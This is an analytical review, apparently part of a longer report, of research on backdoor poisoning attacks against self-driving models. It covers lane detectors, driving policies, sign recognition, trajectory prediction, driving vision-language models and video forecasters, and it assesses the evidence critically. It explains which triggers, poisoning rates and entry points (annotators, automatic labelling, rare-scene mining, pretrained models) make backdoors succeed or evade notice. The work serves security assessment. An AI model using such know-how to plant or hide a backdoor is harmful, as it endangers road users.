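The researchers also tried a version in which the poisoned images look clean and correctly labelled to a person but change when the training software shrinks them. With 200 poisoned images, average errors were between 21.3° and 34.9°, compared with 0.7° to 4.3° for untampered models.

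These angles are more informative than the attack success rate of about 96% in the paper's introduction. The paper does not show how the researchers calculated that rate. In an appendix, they apply a standard success measure and get very low values for every model. They argue that the measure is unsuitable because it averages over all the lane boundaries in the image, while the attack moves only the car's own lane.

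For the physical trials, Han and colleagues used a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, fitted with different types of camera. They drove in a parking area and on an ordinary road, with the cones at several distances. In one run, the smaller vehicle identified a right turn as a left turn and hit trees beside the road. They presented images and videos of the trials but gave no count of how many runs succeeded or failed. This evidence shows that real cones can trigger the backdoor and that the resulting error can affect the steering, but not how reliably either happens.

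Han and colleagues say that the cones work only when both their shape and their position are right, but they report no test of this, such as trying two upright cones, a single fallen cone, or the right pair in the wrong lane. They also don't mention adding such arrangements to the training data. The models may have learned all the requirements, or they may react to any cone near a lane boundary. In the second case, the backdoor would be just as dangerous but much easier to find, because the car would swerve at ordinary roadworks.

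### The movements of other cars

Chen and colleagues ran the missing test in a simulator called MetaDrive. They trained their driving models with offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded drives instead of by driving. Each recording contains what the car observed, what it did and the reward it received. The attacker in this study can change the recordings, as a dishonest annotation firm might, but doesn't control the training.

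The researchers tested three patterns of movement:

- Two cars pass the self-driving car at the same time, one on each side.
- One car passes on one side while another overtakes.
- One car brakes suddenly ahead on the left while another overtakes.

In the main tests, the planted response was a sudden left turn. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data, a far larger share than in the cone experiment, and added an equal number of near-miss examples. They measured mission failure, the share of 100 runs in which the car did not reach its destination safely.

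| Map | Untampered model, no trigger | Two cars pass together | One passes, one overtakes | One brakes, one overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Hard | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The simplest pattern made every run fail. The most complex one was less reliable, and much of its apparent effect on the hard map may be ordinary bad driving. On that map, the untampered model failed in 18% of runs, and the backdoored model failed in 21% without the trigger. The trigger would account for the remaining 35 percentage points or so. Another table in the paper lists the 0.89 under the hard map and the corresponding 1.00 under the medium one, so small differences between those two maps mean little.

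Mission failure is an indirect measure, because a car can fail without turning left. A car braking suddenly ahead might also cause some crashes by itself, and the paper gives no failure rate for an untampered model facing the same manoeuvres. The path measurements help here. On the easy map, the backdoored models strayed from the untampered model's path by an average of 76 to 107 units when the trigger appeared, and by less than 2 when it did not.

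The training method also mattered. With behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning, the backdoored model's mission failure rate on the easy map rose from 0.33 to 0.90 when the trigger, two cars passing together, was present. On the hard map the rate was 0.31 with the trigger and 0.35 without it, so the attack had no visible effect. This offers only a little reassurance to developers who rely on imitation learning, because the cloned model drove poorly to begin with and probably had trouble learning anything on that map.

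The simulator also made the task easier because the model did not have to find the other cars in camera images. It received a list of numbers instead, including its own speed and heading, directions to the next points on its route, and distances to surrounding objects. The experiment therefore tests whether a driving policy can learn a trigger made of movements, but leaves out perception errors that might hide or imitate the pattern. Chen and colleagues left physical tests to future work.

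### Near-miss examples

When Chen and colleagues left out the near-miss examples, a single passing car could set off the left turn that was meant to require two, because the model's observations were so similar in the two cases. The researchers then used the two simpler patterns to measure mission failure in scenes that resembled the trigger without matching it. Models trained without near-miss examples failed in 78% to 100% of these runs, compared with 0% to 13% for models trained with them.

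The remaining failures, at a rate of 13%, could all be ordinary mistakes rather than false activations, because an untampered model fails in 18% to 23% of runs on the medium and hard maps. Near-miss training also did not weaken the backdoor, since mission failure under the real trigger stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers do not report the same comparison for the most complex pattern, where precision would be hardest to achieve.

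A trigger becomes less reliable when the model is also trained on near-misses that closely resemble it. When Chen and colleagues added closer near-misses in a separate test on the easy map, the failure rate dropped from 1.00 to about 0.90 for the two simpler patterns and from 0.90 to 0.79 for the most complex one. They think the model struggled to learn opposite responses to two nearly identical scenes.

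They also failed to tie the trigger to a particular speed. They wanted the backdoor to activate when two cars passed at 60 mph, but it activated at any speed from 25 to 80 mph. Adding near-miss examples at other speeds did not help.

Backdoors in other kinds of model can also respond to inputs other than the intended trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers trained face recognition models with a bandana as the trigger, then tested 26 other accessories. More than half of these set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes triggers made of words in two different parts of a prompt. Some of the words were enough to set off the backdoor unless training included enough examples that paired partial triggers with normal outputs. Covering only a few of the partial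 combinations did not fully prevent this.

Near-miss examples have correct labels, so a reviewer checking them one by one will find nothing wrong. They are also the kind of data a careful developer would add to remove an accidental trigger, such as the snowplough's amber light. If a backdoor already responds too broadly to cones, extra footage of ordinary cones with correct labels might stop most of the false activations while the planted combination still works. With fewer false activations, the car would drive better and the backdoor would be harder to notice.

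### Intricate triggers are harder to plant

Adding requirements to a trigger makes it less likely to occur by chance but gives the network more to learn. Chen and colleagues found that the most complex pattern was consistently less effective than two cars passing together. When they added vehicles to the trigger while keeping the poisoning rate the same, the model failed less often. A higher poisoning rate could make up for this, but it also made the model drive worse when the trigger was absent, which might alert the developer.

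A single car passing or overtaking was very easy to plant as a trigger. With sudden braking as the planted response, it caused mission failure in every run on all three maps. But the model would brake whenever a car passed it, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

Complex triggers may be harder to build partly because they have more near-misses, which are scenes with some of the trigger's features but not all. If a trigger consists of k features that can each be present or absent, there are 2ᵏ − 2 such partial combinations, so two features give two and four features give 14. Clean data may cover the common ones, but an attacker who wants a precise trigger may have to supply the others.

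Adding elements to a trigger can lower its success rate only slightly. When Lin and colleagues extended their face recognition trigger from two people to three and then four, the attack success rate fell from 86.3% to 85.0% to 83.6%. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports the opposite relationship in language models, where triggers with more words worked more reliably and were set off by chance less often. False activations fell from about 1% for one word to 0.1% for four or five.

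The type of feature probably matters more than the number of features. A word is either in a prompt or not, and a face recognition network is already good at telling people apart. But the timing of two moving cars varies continuously, so a network can easily mistake nearly simultaneous movements for simultaneous ones. *ConSeg* (2025) similarly notes that earlier attacks on image models with natural triggers often had low success rates because the signal was weak.

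Rare triggers are a separate difficulty for an attacker who can only change labels. Zhao and colleagues searched a public collection of 118,287 photographs, found 1,779 (1.5%) that matched their umbrella condition, and changed only the labels. In tests on nine new videos, the resulting detectors made the planted error more than 95% of the time when the condition held, including when people and umbrellas moved in and out of position.

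The attack worked only at poisoning rates above 0.9%, which means more than 1,000 matching photographs in this collection. An attacker who cannot add images therefore needs a combination of objects that already appears in about one image in 110. A combination that common will also appear on the road, so people would discover the backdoor sooner, although it could hurt somebody the first time it is triggered.

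An attacker who only draws the labels has to rely on scenes already in the data, so a rarer trigger gives them fewer examples to work with and makes the attack less likely to succeed. Han and colleagues avoided this limit by adding traffic cones to the images. They needed only 20 examples of an arrangement they had never found in real data. Because an attacker who supplies the data can add a scene that almost never occurs, this trade-off gives much less protection against them than against someone who only draws the labels.

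### How rare a combination really is

People often estimate the rarity of a combination by multiplying the frequencies of its parts, which can be badly wrong. Suppose feature A appears in 1 in 100 scenes, B in 1 in 200 and C in 1 in 500. If they occur independently, all three appear together in

1/100 × 1/200 × 1/500 = 1/10,000,000 of scenes.

Road features are seldom independent. Roadworks bring cones, temporary signs and parked lorries to the same place, so a car that sees one is more likely to see the others. The correct formula takes this into account:

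P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

P(B | A) is the share of scenes with A that also contain B. Suppose it is 20%, and that C appears in 10% of the scenes that contain both A and B. The combination then occurs in

1/100 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/5,000 of scenes.

Each feature is as common as before, but the combination is 2,000 times more frequent. In a dataset of a million scenes, the expected number of occurrences rises from 0.1 to 200. A safety assessor who multiplied the separate frequencies would get the lower figure and might dismiss the scene as too rare to test, even though the fleet encountered it every day.

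The error can also go the other way, because some features seldom occur together. Snowploughs and ice-cream vans are both fairly common, but they rarely appear on the same street on the same day. The only way to know how often a combination occurs is to count it, preferably in the places and seasons in which the car will drive.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how often the triggers occur in traffic using NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle movements recorded on two freeways and two city streets in 2005 and 2006. In a sample of 50,000 records, their estimates were 0.130% for two cars passing together, 0.100% for the overtaking pattern and 0.065% for the pattern with braking. They concluded that the triggers are uncommon in everyday driving.

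These percentages are shares of passing events, not of scenes or miles. For the first pattern, about one passing event in 770 involved two cars passing together. The researchers used the same denominator for the other two patterns because they had no better one. They also used a loose test for the braking pattern, searching for a car that stayed about 50 feet ahead for three seconds rather than one that braked suddenly. The figure for the first pattern is useful as a rough estimate, but the other two are less useful.

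Even a pattern that occurs in one of every 770 passes may not be rare for a fleet. If other vehicles pass a car 50 times an hour, an invented but plausible figure for a busy freeway, the car will meet the first pattern about once every 15 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such cars will meet it roughly 65 times an hour. If the backdoor worked on the road as it did in the simulator, the developer would have crashes to investigate on the first day.

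A count of how often the trigger occurs should cover the condition the network has learned, which may be broader than the one the attacker intended. The simulated backdoor responded to two cars passing at almost any normal speed, so counting only cars passing at 60 mph would miss most of the times it could fire. Without training on near misses (scenes that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor), the count would have to include any car passing, which happens constantly.

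The cone arrangement is harder to assess, because Han and colleagues say only that they did not find it in common datasets, without naming the datasets or saying how many images they inspected. By a standard rule, if an event never appears in n independent samples, its true frequency is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a collection the size of TuSimple's training set, that limit is about 1 in 1,200 images. The arrangement could be far rarer, but showing this would take a much larger search. Neighbouring frames of a video are not independent, so a million frames from a few hundred drives would be much weaker evidence than a million separate scenes.

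## Backdoor experiments across the parts of a driving system

The cone and passing-car experiments attacked a lane detector and a model that chooses manoeuvres. Researchers have also planted backdoors in models that read traffic signs, predict where other cars will go, answer questions about a road scene or forecast the next few frames of video. They usually tested one model by itself, and a complete car might have corrected some of the model's errors.

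### A mark that appears under ultraviolet light

A sticker on a stop sign affects every car that passes, and anybody can see it. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a trigger that an attacker could switch on and off, using transparent ink on signs that glows as a red heart under ultraviolet light. The sign looks normal before and after the attack.

Researchers trained four models to overlook a marked sign, to report a stop sign where the marked sign was blank, or to read other marked signs as stop signs. Two were object detectors. The other two, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, were vision-language models that described the sign and recommended an action.

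The researchers tested the detectors on 104 photographs of real signs with the heart glowing. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of them, depending on the model, its training data and the planted response. On ordinary signs, the detectors' average precision fell by only 0.14%.

The conditions were favourable, though. The camera was a phone five metres from the sign, in light about as bright as an overcast day (1,000 lux). At 3,000 lux the success rate dropped to between 84% and 90%, and full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux. The paper also reports success rates of 91% to 96% in sunny weather, so those signs were probably in shade.

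Success also dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres away. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a car acts on a sign only when it is close. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds. It would probably have read the sign correctly from farther away, and software that tracks signs across frames might keep that earlier reading. If the car accepted a false stop sign at 20 metres, it would have to brake hard, at almost 5 m/s², to stop in time, and the driver behind might not expect it.

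The researchers chose a heart because it resembles common graffiti. They report no test with an ordinary painted heart, which might activate the backdoor in daylight without a lamp. If it did, the attacker could not control when the backdoor activates, and the developer would be more likely to discover the fault.

The attacker in this study trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download. The results are a reason to be careful with downloaded models, but weak evidence of what someone could do by adding a few images to a developer's dataset.

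The vision-language models were also unfit to drive before the tampering. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 what a car should do at an ordinary 30 speed-limit sign, its answer was to come to a complete stop before the 30 zone. For a blank sign, its answer was to turn left. The planted advice to stop immediately is easy to measure in such a model, but the experiment cannot show how much worse the backdoor would make a competent driving model.

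### Lanes that move or disappear

Han and colleagues used two cones in a particular arrangement. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) needed only one cone or a patch of mud, which they added to road images with image-generation software. They trained four lane detectors to shift the lane boundaries sideways by 60 pixels, rotate them by nine degrees, or report no lanes.

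The main tests used a poisoning rate of 10% and two public datasets, TuSimple (motorways) and CULane (more complicated city scenes). The table gives the results for the sideways shift.

| Lane detector | Clean accuracy on CULane, untampered | Clean accuracy on CULane, backdoored | Attack success on CULane | Attack success on TuSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 91.6% |
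| ADNet | 85.5% | 82.4% | 68.2% | 72.1% |
| SCNN | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 91.3% |
| RESA | 79.0% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 94.3% |

Attack success here is the share of lane points that the detector placed within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position, and it depends on the detector's overall accuracy. On CULane, the backdoored LaneATT put 74.2% of points in the correct position on ordinary images and the same share in the false position on triggered ones, so it drew false lanes about as accurately as true ones.

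The figures for the other two responses are harder to interpret. A rotated lane stays close to the true lane near the point where the rotation starts, so some points there would count as successes even if the backdoor did nothing. An untampered detector also misses some lanes, which would count as disappearances. The paper gives no success rates for untampered detectors with the trigger in view, so the sizes of these two effects are unknown.

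Liao and colleagues also tested their own version of the cone attack by Han and colleagues, who had reported results only for TuSimple. Averaged over the planted responses, this version succeeded about 90% of the time against three of the four detectors on TuSimple, but less than 70% of the time against all four on CULane. Results from motorway images may therefore overstate how well a lane attack would work in a city.

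The researchers then photographed real cones on four closed roads, by day and at night. With the backdoored LaneATT, the sideways shift had a 57% success rate on 100 photographs, compared with 74% on the edited images. When they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%.

Distance would probably weaken the attack too. The attack succeeded 74% of the time when the mud trigger was 40 pixels wide, but 32% of the time when it was 10 pixels wide. Objects look smaller from farther away, so a car might detect the lane correctly at first and get it wrong only as it approached the mud.

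At a poisoning rate of 1% instead of 10%, the shift still succeeded 64% of the time with LaneATT and 68% with RESA. The paper equates 1% with 177 images, which implies that the researchers trained on about 17,700 images instead of all 88,880 in CULane's training set.

Cones and mud are common on roads, but the August 2025 version of the paper does not report how often they trigger the backdoor by accident. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the attack would remain hidden.

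### False predictions about another car

The trigger for a prediction model can be a movement, so the attacker can drive it past the victim and leave nothing behind.

*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) used an unusual path driven by the nearest car as the trigger, limited to movements a real car could make. After about two seconds of this path, the backdoored model wrongly predicted where the car would go next. The researchers poisoned 5% of the training data and assumed that the attacker did not know which model the developer would use.

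An attack counted as successful if it increased the prediction error by more than a metre compared with an untampered model given the same path. This comparison excludes error caused only by the path being strange. The one-metre threshold has practical meaning because a car of average width in the middle of a city lane has about a metre of space on each side. Across six models and two datasets of recorded traffic, the success rate ranged from 74% to 93%.

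The paper describes the attack as unnoticeable, but this is true of only some of the models. For HiVT, the most accurate model on one dataset, the smallest increase in average error on ordinary scenes was from 0.66 to 0.75 metres, while the trigger raised the error to 3.67 metres. MMTransformer's error on ordinary scenes roughly doubled, from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56, which a developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably investigate.

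The researchers also tried using several cars at once as the trigger, but the 16 success rates they list for one to four cars match the 16 they list for poisoning rates from 5% to 50%, to two decimal places. At least one set must be a mistake, so the paper is not reliable evidence that extra cars make the attack stronger.

Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, tested a composite trigger that required a car to be in a certain position and to brake. The trigger was meant to make the model falsely predict that another vehicle would brake or curve to the right. They measured the average distance between the model's prediction and this planted path, so a smaller distance means a more successful attack. For comparison, the untampered model's average error on ordinary driving was 3.5 metres.

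Neither part of the trigger worked well by itself. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the error was 5.6 metres when the trigger was a car 25 metres ahead, and more than 6.4 metres when it was a car braking at a random position. Raising the rate to 30% reduced these errors to about 3.4 and 4.1 metres, but the braking trigger then raised the error on ordinary scenes above 5 metres. When the trigger combined position and braking, a rate of 5% was enough to reduce the error to about the same level as on ordinary scenes, where the error rose by less than a metre.

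Messaoud and colleagues suggest that the position trigger failed because the dataset already contained many cars in that position, and the vehicles near them behaved normally. Those scenes acted as near-miss examples that contradicted the poisoned ones. Far fewer ordinary scenes would contain a car that was both in the chosen position and braking.

This complicates the earlier finding that intricate triggers are harder to plant, because a trigger with an added requirement can match fewer ordinary scenes that contradict the backdoor. Combining the parts in this experiment fixed the position of the braking car, which had varied in the braking-only test, and this may also have made the pattern easier to learn.

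The trigger car could even be behind the vehicle whose path the model was predicting. Drivers respond mainly to what is ahead of them, so an engineer reviewing the false prediction might not think to look behind the vehicle.

The planted effect was not always large. When the trigger appeared, the predicted path differed from the vehicle's true path by an average of 6.7 metres for the braking response and 4.6 metres for the curve. The curve error was only about a metre more than the model's normal error. The paper proposes a way to count successful attacks but does not report the count, and the conference version still contains drafting notes.

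The paper also notes that prediction models often propose several possible paths, but standard tests score only the one closest to what happened. A backdoor could corrupt the other paths without affecting the score, and a cautious planner may respond to those paths too.

### Models that answer questions about the road

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* describes a two-part trigger that combines graffiti on a building with a question in a language other than the one used in training, such as Chinese instead of English. The researchers planted the backdoor in two versions of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about images from a car's cameras. Each backdoored model was meant to output the attacker's chosen text when both parts were present.

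They also tested each part as a trigger by itself.

| Model size | Trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 million parameters | Graffiti and language | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| 235 million parameters | Graffiti only | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| 235 million parameters | Language only | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| 769 million parameters | Graffiti and language | 75% | 95% | 100% |
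| 769 million parameters | Graffiti only | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 769 million parameters | Language only | 95% | 90% | 100% |

The paper's table shows that the attack succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 10%. The abstract gives a success rate of 90% at that poisoning rate, but in the table 90% is the larger model's average over all three poisoning rates.

The attack's success came mostly from the change of language. In the larger model, the attack succeeded more often with the language change alone than with the graffiti added. A model trained on both parts may have learned to react to the language and ignore the graffiti. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to test that model on graffiti with an English question, and on a Chinese question without graffiti. They report false activations only for clean examples, which do not cover those cases.

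Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test with 20 triggered examples. If so, a measured rate of 75% (15 of 20) would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, and rates of 90% and 95% would differ by only one answer.

An attacker on the street could paint the wall, but the question comes from the car's software or from somebody inside, so the attacker would control only the weaker part of the trigger. The earlier attack with a cone, a football or a red balloon is a better example of what a roadside attacker could do, because the object alone triggered the backdoor.

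The effect on ordinary answers was mixed. In the smaller model, one measure of how closely the wording matched reference answers rose from 62.0 to 65.5, while another fell from 3.20 to 3.07. The paper gives the improvement as a reason monitoring might miss the backdoor. But both scores measure only wording, and the answers were not used to control a car.

### A rider missing from the forecast

A video world model forecasts the next few frames from the ones it has just received. In *BadDreamer*, a second model, the planner, uses this forecast to plan the car's path. The researchers poisoned only the forecasting model's training data and trained the planner on correct driving paths, so they could test whether a planted error would spread from the forecasting model to the planner.

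The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, added to four consecutive frames of recorded video. The table shows how often the rider (or a similar object) was missing from the forecast, how often the planned path continued forward when the car should have given way, and how often both happened in the same test.

| Forecasting model | Object in view | Missing from forecast | Path continues forward | Both |
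|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | Yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | Yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned | Rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

This is direct evidence that a planner trained without tampering can act on a planted error. An engineer would also have little reason to suspect the forecast, because it shows an ordinary clear road. On video without the rider, the backdoored model's images were at least as good as the untampered model's.

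The backdoor was less precise than an attacker would want. A rider in blue or a yellow bicycle caused the complete failure in a quarter to a third of tests. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes, since the untampered model failed with the yellow rider 12.5% of the time. The researchers did not test the untampered model with the rider in blue or the yellow bicycle. If a fleet used the backdoored model, its cars would probably misbehave around many cyclists, which would make the backdoor more dangerous but also easier to discover.

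When some of the tests showed the rider in only part of the four-frame sequence, the rate of complete failure fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. A car might therefore respond normally if the rider were visible only briefly between parked vehicles.

The untampered system is a weak baseline. It dropped an oncoming rider from its forecast in almost one test in five, which would be unacceptable in a driverless car. The number of tests is also unclear. The paper lists 28 validation clips with the rider at the 5% poisoning rate, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5%.

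Finally, the researchers never had a car follow the planned path. They compared the path with what the car should have done, but did not simulate the next moment, when the rider would have been closer and the system would have made a new forecast. The system also used only a front camera, so it had no lidar or radar that might have detected the rider it missed.

### From photographs to a moving car

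The physical tests show that backdoors also work outside edited images, but that results on edited images can overstate how well they work. The glowing heart trigger succeeded on at least 94% of photographs, while the single cone succeeded on only 57%.

How the two attacks were prepared may explain much of this gap. Yuan and colleagues made their poisoned examples from pictures of the real glowing mark in different lighting, then tested the mark from five metres away. Liao and colleagues trained with computer-generated cones, then used real ones of different shapes and colours on unfamiliar roads. A physical trigger is probably more reliable when the poisoned examples resemble the place where the attacker will use it.

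A success rate for separate photographs does not translate directly into a success rate for cars. Suppose a car ignores a change in the lane unless the detector reports it in five consecutive frames. If each frame had an independent 57% chance of showing the false lane, all five would show it only about 6% of the time:

0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06

But consecutive frames are very similar, so if the backdoor works in one, it will probably work in the next. The chance of it working in five in a row could be close to 57%. Researchers would need video from a moving car to find out which estimate is more accurate.

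Other parts of the car might also correct the error. Lidar could detect a rider whom the video forecast leaves out, and a stored map could show a lane that the camera model misses. A false prediction about another car might last only a fraction of a second before that car's real movement contradicts it. None of the experiments on signs, lanes, predictions or video included these safeguards, so they cannot show how often the correction would come in time.

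The rest of a driving system does not always correct an error in one part. In the trial by Han and colleagues, a small test vehicle followed a false lane into trees. Waymo's school-bus failures also show that a car can respond correctly to what it sees, then drive on because another part of the software overrides the decision.

The consequences also depend on the planted response. A car that detects a false stop sign will probably stop, which is dangerous on a fast road but often harmless on a quiet street. If the backdoor instead makes the car miss an oncoming rider, the car may not detect the rider in time to avoid a collision. An attack success rate counts both errors equally.

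### The amount of poisoned data

Most of these experiments used poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, which could be very difficult for an outsider to reach. In the larger of the two datasets that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used, 5% of the training data is about 10,300 recorded sequences. A company that supplies part of a small dataset might be able to contribute that share. A stranger who stages scenes on the road has much less chance, because a robotaxi fleet would have to record enough of them and its developer would have to select them for training.

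The absolute numbers can be less reassuring. Han and colleagues changed the behaviour of their lane detectors with 20 images, and Liao and colleagues needed 177 for their 1% test. The edited clips in *BadDreamer* contained 1,500 frames with the rider.

These experiments do not show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the dataset or a certain number of examples. The researchers increased the number of poisoned examples in datasets of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together. A developer with far more data would have some protection if the share matters, but much less if a fixed number is enough.

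The results also may not apply to commercial models, which are larger and learn from more varied data. The 769-million-parameter DriveVLM was slightly more vulnerable on average than the 235-million-parameter version, but each test had perhaps 20 triggered examples, so the difference could easily be chance.

### The results side by side

The success rates in the table measure different things, so a higher rate does not mean a more dangerous attack.

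| Part of the system | Study | Trigger | Planted response | Poisoning rate | Result with the trigger | Result without it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | Yuan and colleagues | Glowing mark on a sign | Sign missed, invented or misread | Not stated for the main test | 94–100% success | Detector precision down 0.14% | 104 photographs |
| Lane detection | Han and colleagues | Two cones, one fallen | Lane leads the wrong way | 0.6–2.8% | Average error of 18.5–25.7° | About the same as untampered | Stored images and two vehicles |
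| Lane detection | Liao and colleagues | One cone or a patch of mud | Lanes shift, rotate or disappear | 10% | 65–97% on edited images, 57% on photographs | Accuracy down 0.1–3.1 points | Stored images and 100 photographs |
| Path prediction | Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Unusual path of one car | Wrong prediction for that car | 5% | 74–93% success | Error slightly higher to more than doubled | Recorded traffic |
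| Path prediction | Messaoud and colleagues | Position and braking of one car | Another vehicle predicted to brake or turn | 5% | No success rate reported | Error up by less than 1 metre | Recorded traffic |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Chen and colleagues | Movements of two cars | Sudden left turn | 10% | Mission failure in 56–100% of runs | 21% failure on the hard map, against 18% untampered | Simulation |
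| Question answering | *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* | Graffiti and a change of language | Attacker's text | 2.5–10% | 75–100% success | Mixed scores | Stored images |
| Video forecast and planning | *BadDreamer* | Rider in yellow | Rider vanishes and the car continues | 5% | 86.2% for both errors together | No worse than untampered | Stored video |

None of these triggers combines a traffic sign, a signal and a roadside object. The glowing mark, the single cone or mud patch, the yellow rider and the unusual path each involve one object or vehicle. Messaoud and colleagues combined two properties of a single car. Triggers with two cones, two moving cars, or a person and an umbrella are closer to a whole scene, but each uses a narrow set of objects. Lin and colleagues paired two road signs, but not in a street scene.

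Chen and colleagues' trigger is the only composite trigger in the table with measurements showing that the backdoor usually stayed inactive when part of the trigger was missing. Their model did not have to recognise anything in camera images.

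## How poisoned examples enter driving data and what curation can catch

In the experiments described so far, researchers put poisoned examples directly into their own training sets. An attacker targeting a commercial developer would have to get the examples into the developer's data. The examples would then have to survive curation, in which clips are selected, labelled and checked before training.

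### Where somebody could alter a clip

A car in the fleet records a clip, and the developer uploads it, decides whether to keep it and adds labels. Training may also use clips that the developer bought, downloaded or generated, and it may start from a model that another organisation trained. An attacker needs a different kind of access at each of these points.

| Point of entry | What an attacker could change | Access needed |
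|---|---|---|
| Fleet upload | The scene, and the manoeuvre if the attacker is driving | A public road, plus a car in the fleet to control the manoeuvre |
| Purchased or public dataset | Recordings and labels | The supplier's files, or the copy that the developer downloads |
| Outside labelling | Labels, and possibly recorded actions | A job or account at the annotation firm |
| Automatic labelling | Labels for every scene of a chosen kind | The labelling model or its training data |
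| Generated video | What the generated clips show | The source footage or the generator |
| Pretrained model | How later models behave | The model, before the developer downloads it |

A stranger who arranges objects beside a road controls what a passing car's cameras record, but not how the car responds. If the car handles the scene properly, its recorded path is a correct label, and training on the clip works against the attack. A customer whose car uploads its recordings could supply both the scene and a bad manoeuvre, but the developer would still have to select enough of those clips for training from all the fleet's uploads.

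Annotators have more direct control over what the model learns. Chen and colleagues note that two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit the labelling company Scale AI, and that a third used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The attacker in their study could also change the car's recorded actions and rewards. This is more control than is realistic for an annotator, because someone hired to draw boxes around vehicles would normally have no reason to edit the steering record.

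Poisoned labels can also come from a model that labels the data automatically. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, built a dataset of 20,000 rare driving clips from the logs of Motional, a driverless-car company. One Google model identified objects in the images and another explained each driving decision, then people checked the results. If a labelling model had a backdoor, it could mislabel a chosen scene wherever it occurred, without anyone tampering with individual clips.

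Generated data can bring in footage from outside the fleet. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that turns single-camera videos of rare events into multi-camera training clips and estimates the path of the car that recorded them. The system is meant to use the huge number of such videos that already exist. But if a developer collected them from the public, anyone could contribute one. An ordinary dashcam video also has no lidar recording to check it against.

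### Backdoors inherited from another model

Developers often save time by copying the early layers of a published model, which already detect useful features, and training only the last layers on their own data. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *Regula Sub-rosa* that a backdoor can hide in the copied layers. They called it a latent backdoor because it has no visible effect until someone builds a suitable new model from the published one.

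In a traffic-sign test, researchers started with a published model that recognised German signs and had no category for a US stop sign. They altered it so that an image with the trigger produced nearly the same internal signals as a US stop sign. Then, acting as a developer, they used clean data to train the last two of the model's eight layers to recognise 17 kinds of US sign. Those layers learned to classify these signals as a stop sign, which completed the backdoor.

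The new model, built from a tampered original, labelled every triggered image as a stop sign and classified ordinary signs with 88.8% accuracy. In a similar test with a randomly chosen US sign as the target, accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a model built from an untampered original. A developer who inspected every US training image would have found nothing wrong.

The trigger was a computed square pattern covering 4% of the image, not an ordinary road object. The attack also depended on which layers the developer left unchanged. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tried, only retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, and this could make the model less accurate on ordinary images.

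*BadDreamer* provides newer evidence with a more natural trigger. Its planner was trained on correct paths but inherited the forecasting model's error, so reviewing the planner's data would not have revealed the cause.

Retraining the whole inherited model may weaken a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in a language model. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they tested too few mixtures to explain why.

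### How rare-scene mining concentrates poisoned clips

Most driving is routine, and a model learns little from another hour of it, so developers use software to search their logs for unusual scenes. This process is called mining. *SMc2f* (2026), which presents one such system, argues that searching petabytes of recordings by hand would take too long and cost too much.

Mining can greatly increase the share of poisoned clips. Suppose an attacker gets 100 poisoned clips into a collection of 10 million. That is 0.001% of the data. The mining software then selects 20,000 unusual clips, and because the poisoned scenes are unusual, 80 of the 100 are among them:

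80 / 20,000 = 0.4%

Suppose that selecting rare scenes makes the poisoning rate 400 times higher than in the full collection. Real mining is at least as selective. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving for scenes such as construction zones, debris and special vehicles. The software kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original driving. If every poisoned clip survived both steps, the poisoned share of the data would be roughly 3,000 times larger than before.

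This project's public dataset has 2,037 training segments, each 20 seconds long, so 20 poisoned segments would be about 1% of them. The reviewers who chose the segments were checking whether each scene was rare, and a poisoned clip could pass by showing a scene that really is rare.

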